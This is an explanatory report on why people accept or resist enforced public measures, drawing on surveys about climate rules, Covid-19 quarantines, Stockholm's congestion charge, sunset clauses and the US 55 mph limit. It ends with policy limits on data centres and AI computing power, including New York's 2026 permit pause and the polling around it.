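The gap was very large for home heating. If a 21°C living-room limit was voluntary, 63 per cent agreed to keep to it (a 3 or a 4). If it was enforced, only 25 per cent agreed, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 11 to 43 per cent. On average, the cost of control was 52 per cent greater for the climate measures than for the Covid-19 measures (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 65 per cent).

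Control aversion was stronger among people who felt that a measure restricted their freedom. For all five climate measures, this feeling predicted control aversion better than anything else in the survey. Fewer than half of people felt that enforcement would restrict their freedom, ranging from 25 per cent for limits on short-haul flights to 48 per cent for limits on meat. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that good trains may make a limit on flights feel less restrictive, while few people see a good substitute for a warm living room.

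Believing that a measure works also reduced control aversion in most cases. People convinced that masks and travel limits were effective agreed with them more when they were enforced than when they were voluntary. But belief in effectiveness, trust in public institutions and concern about the climate made no clear difference for measures on heating and meat, which Schmelz and Bowles call invasive. Good arguments for a measure may therefore do little to win people over when it affects how they heat their homes or what they eat.

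These are only correlations. As Schmelz and Bowles point out, a keen driver who hates the idea of a car ban may find it comforting to believe that car bans don't work.

The researchers also tried to reduce control aversion by describing the measures differently. Some respondents read that free-riders would be punished, which should reassure conditional cooperators. Others read that limiting one's carbon footprint was a shared moral duty. Neither description had much effect. This is evidence against the idea that people resent enforcement only because they overlook its benefits, though reading a sentence in a questionnaire is much less reassuring than seeing a neighbour fined.

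The survey recorded whether people would be comfortable doing what the measure required, rather than whether they would obey, because most Germans would probably say that they would obey any law. Many of the 75 per cent who did not agree to an enforced heating limit might still have turned down the thermostat.

The gap may also exaggerate how much enforcement reduces goodwill. Some of the 63 per cent may have agreed to a voluntary limit because they could ignore it on a cold evening. Asking each person both questions could also encourage them to give different answers. However, an earlier Covid-19 survey that asked each person only one of the questions gave similar results.

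When Russian gas deliveries fell a few months later, Germans saved a lot of gas even though no law limited how warm they could keep their living rooms. However, higher prices also gave them a reason to save.

### When a ban can still work

Schmelz and Bowles do not conclude that governments should give up on bans. In their model, electric cars become cheaper to own as more people buy them, because factories produce them at larger scale and charging stations become profitable. Like the example of the 100 people, the model has two stable outcomes, one with few electric cars and one with many.

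A ban on petrol cars in city centres then makes petrol cars less useful, but it also makes some drivers less willing to buy an electric car for the sake of the climate. If this loss of willingness is moderate, the ban can push sales past the tipping point, and the government can lift it once electric cars are cheap enough to spread without it. If the loss is strong enough, sales fall back when the ban ends. The model shows that a temporary ban could work, but the survey data cannot show which case applies to a real city.

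The anger may also spread to other policies. In 2023 Germany's government passed a law that in effect banned most new gas heating systems, though with exemptions and subsidies. Opponents named it the "heating hammer" and far-right parties used it against the government, according to an article from the environmental news site Grist, reprinted by Mother Jones (2026). The coalition broke up over the budget in November 2024, so the economist Gernot Wagner goes too far when he says in the article that the government basically fell because people thought it was banning gas. But the law did become a lasting symbol of interference.

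Samuel Bowles says in the same article that people do not feel controlled by a higher price. That may be true, but the yellow vest protests showed that people can resist a higher price as fiercely as they resist being controlled if they think the price is unfair.

### Trust in government and the timing of a mandate

Control aversion is not universal. Schmelz asked 4,799 Germans similar paired questions during the first lockdown in spring 2020. The share who were less willing when a measure was enforced ranged from 25 per cent for travel limits to 40 per cent for a contact-tracing app. Between 12 and 28 per cent were more willing, as conditional cooperators might be, and roughly half gave the same answer both times. For masks and travel limits, the two effects cancelled out on average.

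People who trusted the government were less averse to enforcement, while people who trusted most other people were more averse to it. Someone who already expects her neighbours to comply gains little assurance from a penalty, and may take it as a sign that the government does not trust her. Older people who had grown up in communist East Germany were less averse to most enforced measures than West Germans of the same age, even three decades after the regime fell. So people may tolerate enforcement because they are used to it, rather than because they trust the government.

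The survey answers predicted behaviour fairly well when measures were voluntary. Of the respondents, 36 per cent fully agreed to use the app if it was voluntary. Six weeks after its launch, people had downloaded it onto about 37 per cent of the phones that could run it, though some people may never have used it.

Views of enforcement changed as the pandemic went on. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed the same 2,653 people in the spring and autumn of 2020. The share who fully agreed to be vaccinated if it was compulsory fell from 44 to 28 per cent, even though daily infections had risen fifteenfold. Willingness to be vaccinated voluntarily hardly changed, so people seem to have turned against compulsion rather than the vaccine.

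The survey followed the same people over time, and those whose trust in public institutions fell were more likely to turn against compulsory vaccination. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a one-time survey, because it rules out fixed differences between people, such as upbringing. But the link between changes in trust and changes in willingness was less than a third as strong as the link between trust and willingness at a single point in time. Trust also stayed high on average, so a general loss of trust cannot explain the fall in willingness. If the same is true elsewhere, one-time surveys greatly overstate how much trust affects people's response to a mandate.

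Schmelz and Bowles added a third round of questions in May 2021 (*Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, 2022). Of the 2,018 people who took part in all three rounds, 3.3 per cent opposed voluntary vaccination and 16.5 per cent opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of the second group had been willing to have a voluntary vaccine at least once. An early mandate might therefore have turned passing doubts into firm opposition.

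By the summer of 2021 a mandate would have carried much less risk. About 73 per cent of German adults had received at least one dose by late July, the same share who in May had been willing to be vaccinated or were already fully vaccinated. The survey suggests that a mandate would then have turned about as many undecided people in favour of vaccination as against it. Most of the people a mandate could have alienated had already received a dose. This resembles the last row of the table above, where enforcement drives away the same ten people but does little harm because most others already comply. However, people who had been vaccinated willingly might still have objected to compulsory boosters.

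### Misjudging how many others agree

In the example of the 100 people, a government could raise compliance from 30 to 80 without any penalty by convincing the 50 conditional cooperators that enough others would comply. It is more likely to succeed if people underestimate how willing others are to comply.

People often underestimate public support for climate policies. Poortinga (2025), in *The role of policy appraisals and second-order beliefs in public support*, a study from Cardiff University, asked 2,002 people in the UK about six of 12 climate policies. Participants said whether they supported each policy. Half then guessed what share of the population supported it, and the other half guessed what share opposed it, to check that the wording did not drive the result. On average, people underestimated support by about 18 percentage points and overestimated opposition by 16.

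The misjudgement was smaller for the kinds of measure that resemble emergency rules.

| Type of policy | How far people underestimated support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| New services, such as charging points for electric cars | 17–30 |
| Subsidies | 21–25 |
| Restrictions, such as phasing out gas boilers | 4–21 |
| Taxes | 9–13 |

Most of the taxes and restrictions were unpopular, and people knew it. Only 21 per cent supported phasing out meat and dairy products, for example. The exception was phasing out petrol and diesel cars, which 55 per cent supported and many people wrongly thought was unpopular. Telling people the true level of support is therefore most useful for popular measures, and could backfire for the others if it confirms that few people support them.

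It is also uncertain how much learning the true level of support for a policy would change people's minds. Poortinga found that people who thought a policy was popular tended to support it, but supporters may simply assume that others agree with them. Experiments that told people the true figures have had mixed results. Conditional cooperators also need to know what others will do, and a neighbour who supports a heating limit in a survey may still turn up her radiator. They can learn more about others' behaviour from figures for actual energy use, like those Japan published in 2011, than from a poll.

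### People who cannot afford to comply

All of this assumes that people who are willing to comply are able to. Suppose ten of the 30 willing people in the example go to work because they would lose their wages if they stayed at home. The number certain to comply under a penalty falls from 50 to 40, as it did when the penalty made ten people angry. But this time a better explanation or a more trusted government would not get these ten to comply.

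For *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance*, Bodas and Peleg (2020) surveyed 563 people in Israel in late February 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and another 511 in the third week of March. They asked people whether they would stay in quarantine if a medical official told them to and the state made up their lost wages, and then whether they would do so without that compensation.

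| | February 2020 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Would quarantine with pay | 94% | 96% |
| Would quarantine without pay | 57% | 71% |

In February, only about 11 per cent of people said they would not quarantine without pay, while roughly a third were unsure. More were willing in March, when they were also more worried about the virus and trusted the health ministry more, but a quarter of the sample still would not commit to quarantining unless the state paid. Among employed people, 37 per cent would not commit without pay, compared with 20 per cent of the unemployed, who had no wages to lose.

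The survey may have exaggerated the effect. People answered the same question twice, first with pay and then without, which made the money stand out. They also had a reason to tell researchers they needed the money.

Pay seemed to matter even more as the pandemic went on. Bodas, Wine and Peleg (2023), in *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling*, repeated the questions in January 2022, when only 25 per cent of Israelis had much trust in the health ministry's instructions, down from almost 75 per cent in March 2020. By then 81 per cent would quarantine with pay but only 38 per cent without it. Over the same period, the share who thought that prosecuting people who broke quarantine would increase compliance fell from 79 to 46 per cent. Many Israelis had already been through quarantine by January 2022 and the Omicron variant was milder, so the loss of trust does not explain the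 whole change.

A fine that is rarely enforced may not be enough to make people isolate if they would lose wages, but paying them to isolate can make it effective. Suppose a cleaner in England earned £80 a day, had no sick pay and would miss seven shifts by isolating, losing £560. From September 2020 she risked a £1,000 fine for a first offence. If she thought she had a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the fine would cost her £50 on average, far less than her lost wages. Her chance of being caught would have to exceed 56 per cent for the fine to outweigh those wages. If the government paid her £500 to isolate, she would lose only £60, and a chance of just over 6 per cent would be enough.

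She could also avoid the problem by not getting tested. Before introducing the fines, the British government considered *Engagement and adherence trade-offs for SARS-CoV-2 contact tracing*, which modelled what would happen if penalties made infected people less likely to report themselves. In the model, outbreaks could become harder to control, even if more of those who did report stayed at home. But the model assumed that fines would discourage reporting, and too many other rules changed that autumn to test that assumption.

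### Isolation in Britain

Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, analysed 37 British surveys with 74,699 responses. About 70 per cent of people without symptoms said they would stay at home completely if they developed any. Between October 2020 and January 2021, only 42.5 per cent of those with symptoms reported staying at home for the ten days the guidance required. The most common reason for going out was to buy groceries or medicine (21.5 per cent), followed by going to work (15.8 per cent). Others went out to exercise, because they were bored or to care for someone vulnerable.

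The evidence that money made the difference is mixed. Over the longer period from April 2020, people in financial hardship and key workers, such as those in health care and food, were less likely to report that they had stayed at home since their symptoms began. But that measure counted people as not having stayed at home even if they went out only after the required period. On the more accurate measure, Smith and colleagues found no clear link with hardship or key work. That measure covered only about a third as many people, so it could have missed a modest link with key work. But the average hardship score, on a scale from 3 to 15, was almost the same among those who stayed at home (10.0) and those who did not (10.2).

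The low adherence figure also overstates the danger. *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic* cites interviews in which people described breaking the rules in fairly safe ways, such as exercising outdoors away from others.

People who knew they were infected reported much higher compliance. ONS, Britain's national statistics office, interviewed 1,006 people in England who had tested positive in early 2022, when isolating was still a legal duty, and 80 per cent said they had followed the rules completely. Reported compliance was 73 per cent between the start of symptoms and the test result, and 98 per cent in the 24 hours after the result. Knowing they were infected probably mattered, as well as the law. But respondents also had a strong reason to tell an official survey that they had fulfilled a legal duty.

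Among those who were not retired, 24 per cent had lost income by isolating. The government offered £500 to some people on low incomes, but 94 per cent of those interviewed had not applied. Of those who had not, two-thirds knew about the payment but were not eligible, and another 20 per cent had never heard of it. Even a generous payment can do little for compliance if few people can claim it.

The legal duty to isolate ended on 24 February 2022. In the earlier survey, 72 per cent had said they would isolate even without a legal requirement. In March, only 53 per cent of people who tested positive isolated fully, according to The Independent's *Only half of people with Covid fully self-isolating since rule change*.

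The fall suggests that the law made a difference, and that some people had overestimated their willingness to isolate without it. But the end of the law may not explain all of the fall. Planet Radio's *Covid self-isolation restrictions end in England today* reports that the £500 payment ended along with the duty, so the poorest workers lost their means of complying at the same time. People may also have taken the end of the law as a sign that the danger had passed. And the standard may have become stricter, because the earlier survey defined isolation as staying at home without visitors, while The Independent counts keeping away from one's own household as part of isolating fully.

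## How long acceptance lasts and how measures end

People in England had lived under various Covid-19 rules for almost two years when the legal duty to isolate ended in February 2022. In March 2020 the British government had worried that people would soon tire of a lockdown and start to break it. If people do tire that quickly, a government should save its strictest measures for when they will do the most good. The British put up with food rationing for 14 years, but rationing interferes with daily life much less than a lockdown does.

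### The dispute over "behavioural fatigue"

The government called its worry "behavioural fatigue". *The UK COVID-19 Response* accepts that the idea is plausible, but argues that an intuition did not justify delaying a measure that could save lives. By 16 March 2020, 681 British behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, reports that the government produced none. Harvey also looked for evidence, including in other areas of behaviour, and concluded that it was too weak to limit what governments do.

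Even if people do tire of restrictions, delaying a lockdown may be the wrong response, because a later lockdown may have to last longer. Suppose infections double every three and a half days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it. Waiting a week multiplies infections by four, and the lockdown then takes four extra weeks to undo that increase. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* suggests that if Britain had introduced restrictions sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

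### What people did during 2020

Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, tracked how well people kept to the rules over time, using 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone location data from 124. They compared each behaviour with its level in the first 30 days after a country's first compulsory measure. They also adjusted for how strict the rules were at the time, so a fall means that people did less than the strictness of the rules would predict. The table shows the changes in the surveys, on a five-point scale.

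| Behaviour | After five to six months | After seven to eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

People kept up the easy habit and partly gave up the demanding ones. The decline in distancing slowed over time and then partly reversed, so people did not just grow steadily more tired. At its lowest point, their combined distancing score had fallen by 15 per cent, from about 4.2 to 3.6. Measured in standard deviations, the fall was about the same in the surveys (0.76) as in the phone data (0.70). The phone data seem to show a much bigger fall, because visits to shops and places of recreation recovered almost half of their initial drop, but the two measures use different scales.

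Distancing may have declined for reasons besides weariness. It deprives people of income and company, which could explain why it declined while mask-wearing spread. But it declined more in rich countries than in poor ones, the opposite of what we would expect if lost income were the main reason, though people in the poorest countries had also distanced less to begin with. Fading fear probably contributed too, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for trends in deaths and for how often people searched for news of the virus. People may also have learned how to go out more safely.

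Distancing declined less in countries where people trusted one another. After six to seven months, visits to shops and places of recreation had risen by about 15 percentage points more in countries with low trust in other people than in those with high trust. Trust in institutions made no clear difference. High-trust countries had started with less distancing, so the two groups ended up roughly level. Still, the result fits Levi's view that people keep doing their share if they expect others to. Trust in politicians seemed to matter in Europe when the first lockdowns began, but trust in other people may matter more as the months pass.

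The Dutch study *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* surveyed 20,475 people at six points between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for most measures rose and fell roughly in line with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, while reported behaviour was mostly stable. If weariness had been the main influence, support should have declined steadily, however severe the pandemic was. But the study began nine months into the pandemic, so it would have missed any early drop.

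But some people did get tired of the rules. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* found that Danes and Germans who felt wearier reported following health advice less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel less motivated also lowered their intention to follow the advice. This is evidence against Harvey's suggestion that fatigue may be a myth, but it does not show that a whole population will give up within weeks, as the British government feared.

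### Political discontent

People may follow emergency rules and still turn against the government that imposed them. *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues, 2022) studied this in seven European countries and the United States. According to a summary in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, fatigue increased over time, with stricter rules, and when the pandemic became less severe. In Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States*, the researchers link this fatigue to support for protests and to people's worries about their own political rights.

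*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* looked at changes within individuals in four Western democracies. As people came to feel more burdened by the pandemic, they became less satisfied with their political system and more open to misinformation and populist ideas. However, a new misfortune, such as losing a job, could have caused both the greater sense of burden and the changes in attitude. People's solidarity with one another did not decline during the first year.

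A government that tracks only compliance can miss this kind of discontent. The Dutch mostly kept complying even as public support for the rules rose and fell.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

Acceptance can also grow with experience. In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers €1 to €2 each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day. The city planned to hold a referendum afterward. Its Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce road tolls, but broke that promise after the Green Party demanded a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government.

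*The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports the share of residents who supported the charge, excluding blank votes and people with no opinion.

| Date | Support (%) |
|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | 43 |
| Just before the trial | 34 |
| During the trial, 2006 | 53 |
| Referendum, September 2006 | 53 |
| December 2007, after the charge became permanent | 65 |
| Late 2013 | 72 |

The benefit was larger than most people had expected. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent. The burden also seems to have been lighter than people had feared. Researchers compared drivers' own accounts with traffic counts and found that drivers had not noticed about three-quarters of the reduction in their trips. Eliasson adds that people tend to resist any change and then get used to it.

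Self-interest explains only part of the shift. Support fell before the trial and rose afterwards even among people without a car. Among drivers who often paid, it rose from a low of 15 per cent to 53 per cent by 2011. Eliasson thinks the early debate became a moral argument about cars, which put off even people who would never pay. The referendum then gave the charge the democratic approval it had lacked. A new centre-right government, whose parties had opposed the charge, kept it and set aside the revenue for a bypass, which reassured drivers that the charge was not an attack on them.

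People also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29 per cent of voters were supporters who said they had become more positive that year. A year later, only 13 per cent of voters remembered becoming more positive in 2006. Asking people how their views have changed can therefore miss many whose views did change.

The order of trial and vote probably mattered a great deal. *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, by the environmental campaign group T&E, reports that Edinburgh clearly rejected a charge in a referendum held before any charge began, while opposition in London largely disappeared once drivers had tried the charge there. Nobody can know whether a trial would have won over Edinburgh. Stockholm's result was also close, and adding the votes held in some suburbs produced a majority against the charge. But only suburbs with centre-right majorities and polls showing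 opposition to the charge had organised a vote. Support does not always keep rising with experience, either. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that it slipped a little after the authorities revised the charges in Stockholm and Gothenburg.

The Stockholm trial had advantages that emergency measures often lack. Drivers paid a few euros, saw shorter queues within weeks, and knew that the city could switch the system off. The city did switch it off before the referendum, so by the time they voted, drivers had lived both with and without the charge. A café owner who closes for two months loses far more and cannot see the infections she has prevented. A mine that has been flooded cannot reopen for a few weeks to let people compare life with and without it. Support for the charge rose in Stockholm. American support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020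 and then levelled off, according to *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*.

### Sunset clauses and the Coronavirus Act

If experience alone does not persuade people to accept a measure, a government can promise that it will end. A sunset clause ends the measure on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Some laws require regular votes on whether to continue the measure. A government can also publish the conditions under which it will lift the measure. Governments face the same choices with emergency powers over AI models.

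People seem to care how long a measure lasts. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which lengthening a lockdown reduced acceptance more than anything else. The extent and flexibility of the restrictions made little difference. In a Spanish survey, people were also less willing to stay confined for longer periods. But the German experiment varied the lockdown's length, not the rule for ending it. A lockdown that parliament may extend after eight weeks differs from one that will certainly last eight weeks. The case for sunset clauses therefore rests mainly on argument and examples.

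Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 had a sunset clause and regular votes on whether to keep its temporary powers. It ran to more than 340 pages, and Parliament debated it for just over 13 hours, according to *Renewing powers under the Coronavirus Act 2020* (CVRO, 2021), a briefing by researchers who monitored pandemic laws. Ministers wrote in the UK government's *Coronavirus Act analysis* that they had chosen a two-year limit so that the powers would stay available for "a reasonable length of time". PoliticsHome quoted an MP who wanted a "brick-wall stop" after 12 months. The government instead offered a vote every six months, which *Six-Monthly Votes on the Coronavirus Act 2020* (de Londras, 2021) describes as a compromise. If the House of Commons voted against keeping the temporary powers, section 98 of the *Coronavirus Act 2020* required ministers to end them within 21 days.

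The Commons voted to keep the powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Act renewal* notes that the rules normally limit such a debate to 90 minutes, although in March 2021 MPs agreed to consider the motion as part of a wider debate. These large majorities are weak evidence that MPs approved of every power, because they could not reject one and keep the rest. To vote against police powers to detain potentially infectious people, an MP also had to vote against emergency rules on sick pay. The Bingham Centre, a legal research institute, called the vote an "all or nothing event". Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act* reports that a committee of MPs made the same complaint and criticised the government for not explaining why the Act should last two years.

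The votes also gave MPs less control over daily life than they seemed to. In England, ministers had made the lockdown rules mainly under a 1984 public health law, so rejecting the Coronavirus Act would not have lifted the restrictions.

The sunset clause ended most of the temporary powers still in force on 24 March 2022. Ministers extended five of them. According to the UK government's *13th Coronavirus Act report* (2022), the extension took effect that day, although the Commons did not approve it until 29 March and the Lords until 25 April. Other parts of the Act were permanent from the start. England had lifted its last restrictions by 24 March, so the Act provides little evidence of whether a sunset clause can remove powers that ministers still badly want.

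Anti-terrorism laws suggest that a sunset clause constrains a government most when the government cannot count on winning the vote to extend it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Canada gave its authorities new investigative powers that would expire in early 2007 unless both houses of parliament extended them, as Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* describes. The government wanted to keep them but had no majority, and the opposition let them lapse. Britain's new powers were due to expire after 15 months, but ministers could extend them for a year at a time. Parliament approved two extensions, and replaced the power to detain foreign suspects without trial only after the country's highest court had ruled against it.

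### Promises about when a measure will end

Setting a date and repeatedly moving it may be worse than setting no date. On 16 December 2020, Boris Johnson assured the public that three households could still meet on Christmas Day. Three days later he announced new restrictions for areas under the strictest rules. Hallett concluded that Johnson's optimism risked damaging trust and compliance in later lockdowns, though she did not measure either effect. She praised leaders in Wales and Northern Ireland for being more cautious. In July 2020 the Welsh first minister had warned that the pandemic would not be over by Christmas.

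Publishing the conditions for lifting a measure can help a government justify a delay. In February 2021 the UK government published a plan for ending England's third lockdown, with the earliest possible date for each step and four tests covering vaccines, hospital admissions and new variants. When the Delta variant spread, Prime Minister Boris Johnson delayed the last step from 21 June to 19 July and could cite the tests as his reason. But the tests contained no numbers, so people could not check whether the country had met them. A numerical threshold would be easier to check, but could prove too strict or too lax if the danger changed.

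### The 55 mph speed limit

The United States introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in early 1974 to save fuel during the Arab oil embargo. The law was due to lapse by mid-1975, but Congress made the limit permanent at the start of that year, after the embargo had ended. By then, supporters of the limit were defending it as a way to save lives, according to *10th Anniversary of the Repeal of the 55 NMSL* by the National Motorists Association, which campaigned against it.

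Safety was a good reason to keep the lower speed limit. A committee of the Transportation Research Board, an American research body, estimated that slower driving was still saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year a decade later. So keeping a measure after its emergency ends is not necessarily a mistake. But Americans had agreed to drive slowly because petrol was short, and the law now required them to do it indefinitely for a different purpose.

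Americans went on supporting the 55 mph speed limit while increasingly ignoring it. In Gallup polls, 73 per cent favoured it in 1974 and 66 per cent still did in 1986. Yet by 1984 most drivers were exceeding it, and in 1986 only 17 per cent of people said they observed it all the time. The Transportation Research Board noted that several states had also weakened their penalties by 1982. Under British bread rationing, by contrast, people complied even as their acceptance weakened. This may be because shoppers could not easily evade the ration, while drivers could speed at little risk and see most others doing it.

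Congress later allowed 65 miles an hour on some rural roads, and in December 1995 it returned full control of speed limits to the states, according to the Federal Highway Administration. National limits had lasted two decades despite the original sunset clause, because the clause only required Congress to decide again, and Congress kept them for a different reason.

### Waiting for a measure to expire

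A fixed end date that is close may also encourage people to wait a measure out instead of making investments that would help them cope with it. Suppose a taxi driver loses $50 a month in fares because of a petrol ration, and could avoid the loss by paying $600 for a more efficient engine. If he is sure the ration will end in six months, the engine would save him only $300, so he waits. If he expects the ration to last two years, the engine would save him $1,200, so he buys it. Similarly, a company that opposes a rule might spend the time until it expires on lawsuits instead of preparing to comply.

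This objection is weaker for measures that depend on daily behaviour. Nobody can put off staying at home until after the lockdown, although some people may relax early once the end is close. The possibility of renewal also makes waiting riskier, since the taxi driver cannot be sure that the ration will end on schedule. But an end date that can be extended gives less comfort to people who are complying and want to know how much longer they must do so.

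A government can avoid part of the problem by tying the end of a measure to the level of danger rather than to a date. If it promises to lift electricity quotas once the reservoirs reach a certain level, people can bring the end closer by saving power, but not by just waiting. Each household's saving makes almost no difference to the reservoirs, so the promise works best if people expect their neighbours to save too.

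## Limits on data centres and computing power

A limit on compute needs the cooperation of only a few companies, whereas petrol rationing needs that of millions of drivers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that most of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Officials could inspect those far more easily than every petrol tank or living room. Voters can't break a limit on compute, but they can punish a government for imposing one or for failing to, so their acceptance matters more than their compliance.

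### Three ways to limit compute

A government can refuse or delay permits for new data centres. It can ban companies from selling advanced chips to certain buyers, as the United States does with some exports to China. It can also cap the amount of computing power developers may use to train a model.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In the scheme he describes, countries would agree to cap the computing power used to train AI and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory and restrict research into more efficient training, because such research could let developers build a dangerous model without exceeding the cap.

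People could keep using the AI models that already exist. Training one of the most advanced models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. That makes it much easier to stop a company from training a model than to stop people from using it.

| Limit | Who pays first | What the wider public may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying building permits | Developers, builders, and towns that hoped for jobs and tax revenue | Cheap or fast AI services, if demand outgrows the data centres |
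| Restricting chip sales | Chipmakers and the customers they have to refuse | Little in the selling country, but more in countries that cannot buy the chips |
| Capping training runs | Companies developing the largest models | Future improvements, such as faster medical research |

Some people may gain from a delay in building data centres, because having fewer of them could reduce electricity demand and lower bills. Petrol rationing, by contrast, burdens nearly every driver from the first week.

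### New York's pause on large data centres

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to pause construction of large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that stops the state's environmental agency from granting certain permits to data centres that can use 50 megawatts of electricity or more. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as projects whose applications the agency had already judged complete. It does not affect local permits.

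Hochul's stated reasons were rising electricity bills, strain on the grid and harm to the environment, especially the water supply. By May 2026, projects waiting to connect to the state's grid had requested nearly 12 gigawatts, enough to supply about 240 data centres using 50 megawatts each. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* counted four very large data centres operating in the state and applications for 39 more.

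Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order itself sets no deadline. The pause ends when a state department finishes studying the environmental effects of data centres. New York's developers can do little to end it sooner, whereas Brazilians could help refill their reservoirs by saving power.

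The order had little to do with the dangers of AI models. *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026) describes how Hochul addressed those separately, through a new office that would collect reports of serious safety incidents from AI developers. New York is therefore evidence of whether people accept a limit on data centres for local reasons, but only indirect evidence of whether they would accept one meant to slow AI.

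It was also an easy test. Hochul had earlier said that municipalities should decide the matter, but data centres had become unpopular and she was running for re-election in November.

Estimates of the effect on investment are rough. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion in its headline. Yet Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes a single $19.4 billion project in Genesee County, which Hochul's staff expected the order to affect if the project still needed state permits. Neither figure measures how much investment New York will permanently lose, because developers can either wait or build elsewhere.

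The president of a plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs". *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026) reports similar warnings.

The effect on the country's computing power is probably small. At the end of 2025, data centres in New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts in operation, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. A company that cannot build in New York can still build in Virginia, so most AI users would notice nothing.

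New York may soon go further. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) reports that in September Governor Hochul announced transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for data centre developers and operators. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, which would pause permits for data centres above 20 megawatts and require a public hearing before later approvals. In early December the bill had not yet reached the governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). By 12 February 2027, state officials must also publish a proposal for connecting large electricity users to the grid, as *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains.

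Other states have been more cautious. Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause, but the governor vetoed it because it could endanger projects with local support. Arizona paused new sales tax breaks for data centres for three years. In Pennsylvania, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a July poll in which 56 per cent of voters approved of Governor Josh Shapiro but only 24 per cent approved of his handling of data centres. The next month he announced what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation".

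The federal government opposed limits on building data centres. In July the Trump administration argued that such limits could leave the United States behind in the AI race. It promoted a voluntary pledge to hold down electricity costs, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed it.

### What New Yorkers thought

Straight Arrow's *New York becomes first state to hit pause* reports a Siena poll in which 46 per cent of New Yorkers supported a one-year pause, 21 per cent opposed it and 33 per cent were undecided. Siena Research Institute's *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Edge Up* (2026) describes the question slightly differently, as whether a pause would be good for New York. A person could think a pause would be good for the state and still want a data centre in her own town.

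Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll of Likely New York State Voters* (2026) found that by early August, three weeks after the order, 52 per cent called the pause the right decision and 25 per cent disagreed. New Yorkers had experienced almost none of its effects by then, unlike in Stockholm, where support for the congestion charge rose once drivers had tried it. The August poll used a new question and interviewed likely voters instead of all registered voters, which could explain the rise in support. Opposition also rose, so some undecided people may have made up their minds.

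Support for the pause crossed party lines. In June, Republicans thought it would be good for the state by 40 per cent to 27 (WSHU, 2026), and in August they called it the right decision by the same margin.

Support for a ban was lower in a poll that offered alternatives. The Empire Center's *New Yorkers Prioritize Low Energy Prices* reports that only a third of 600 likely voters surveyed in early July supported a blanket ban. Most wanted data centres to build their own power sources or pay to keep costs down for everyone else. The Empire Center is a think tank that opposes the ban, but the result is plausible. If people dislike data centres because of their electricity bills, a rule that keeps those bills down should satisfy many of them.

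### How the question changes the answer

National polls all find more opposition to local data centres than support for them, but they differ greatly on how much. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) asked people in March whether they strongly or somewhat favoured, or strongly or somewhat opposed, an AI data centre in their area. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that also let people answer "neither". RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* cites a poll by The Economist and YouGov.

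| Poll | "Neither" offered? | Oppose (%) | Support (%) | Other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Yes | 49 | 21 | 30 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | No | 71 | 27 | 2 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Yes | 61 | 14 | 25 |
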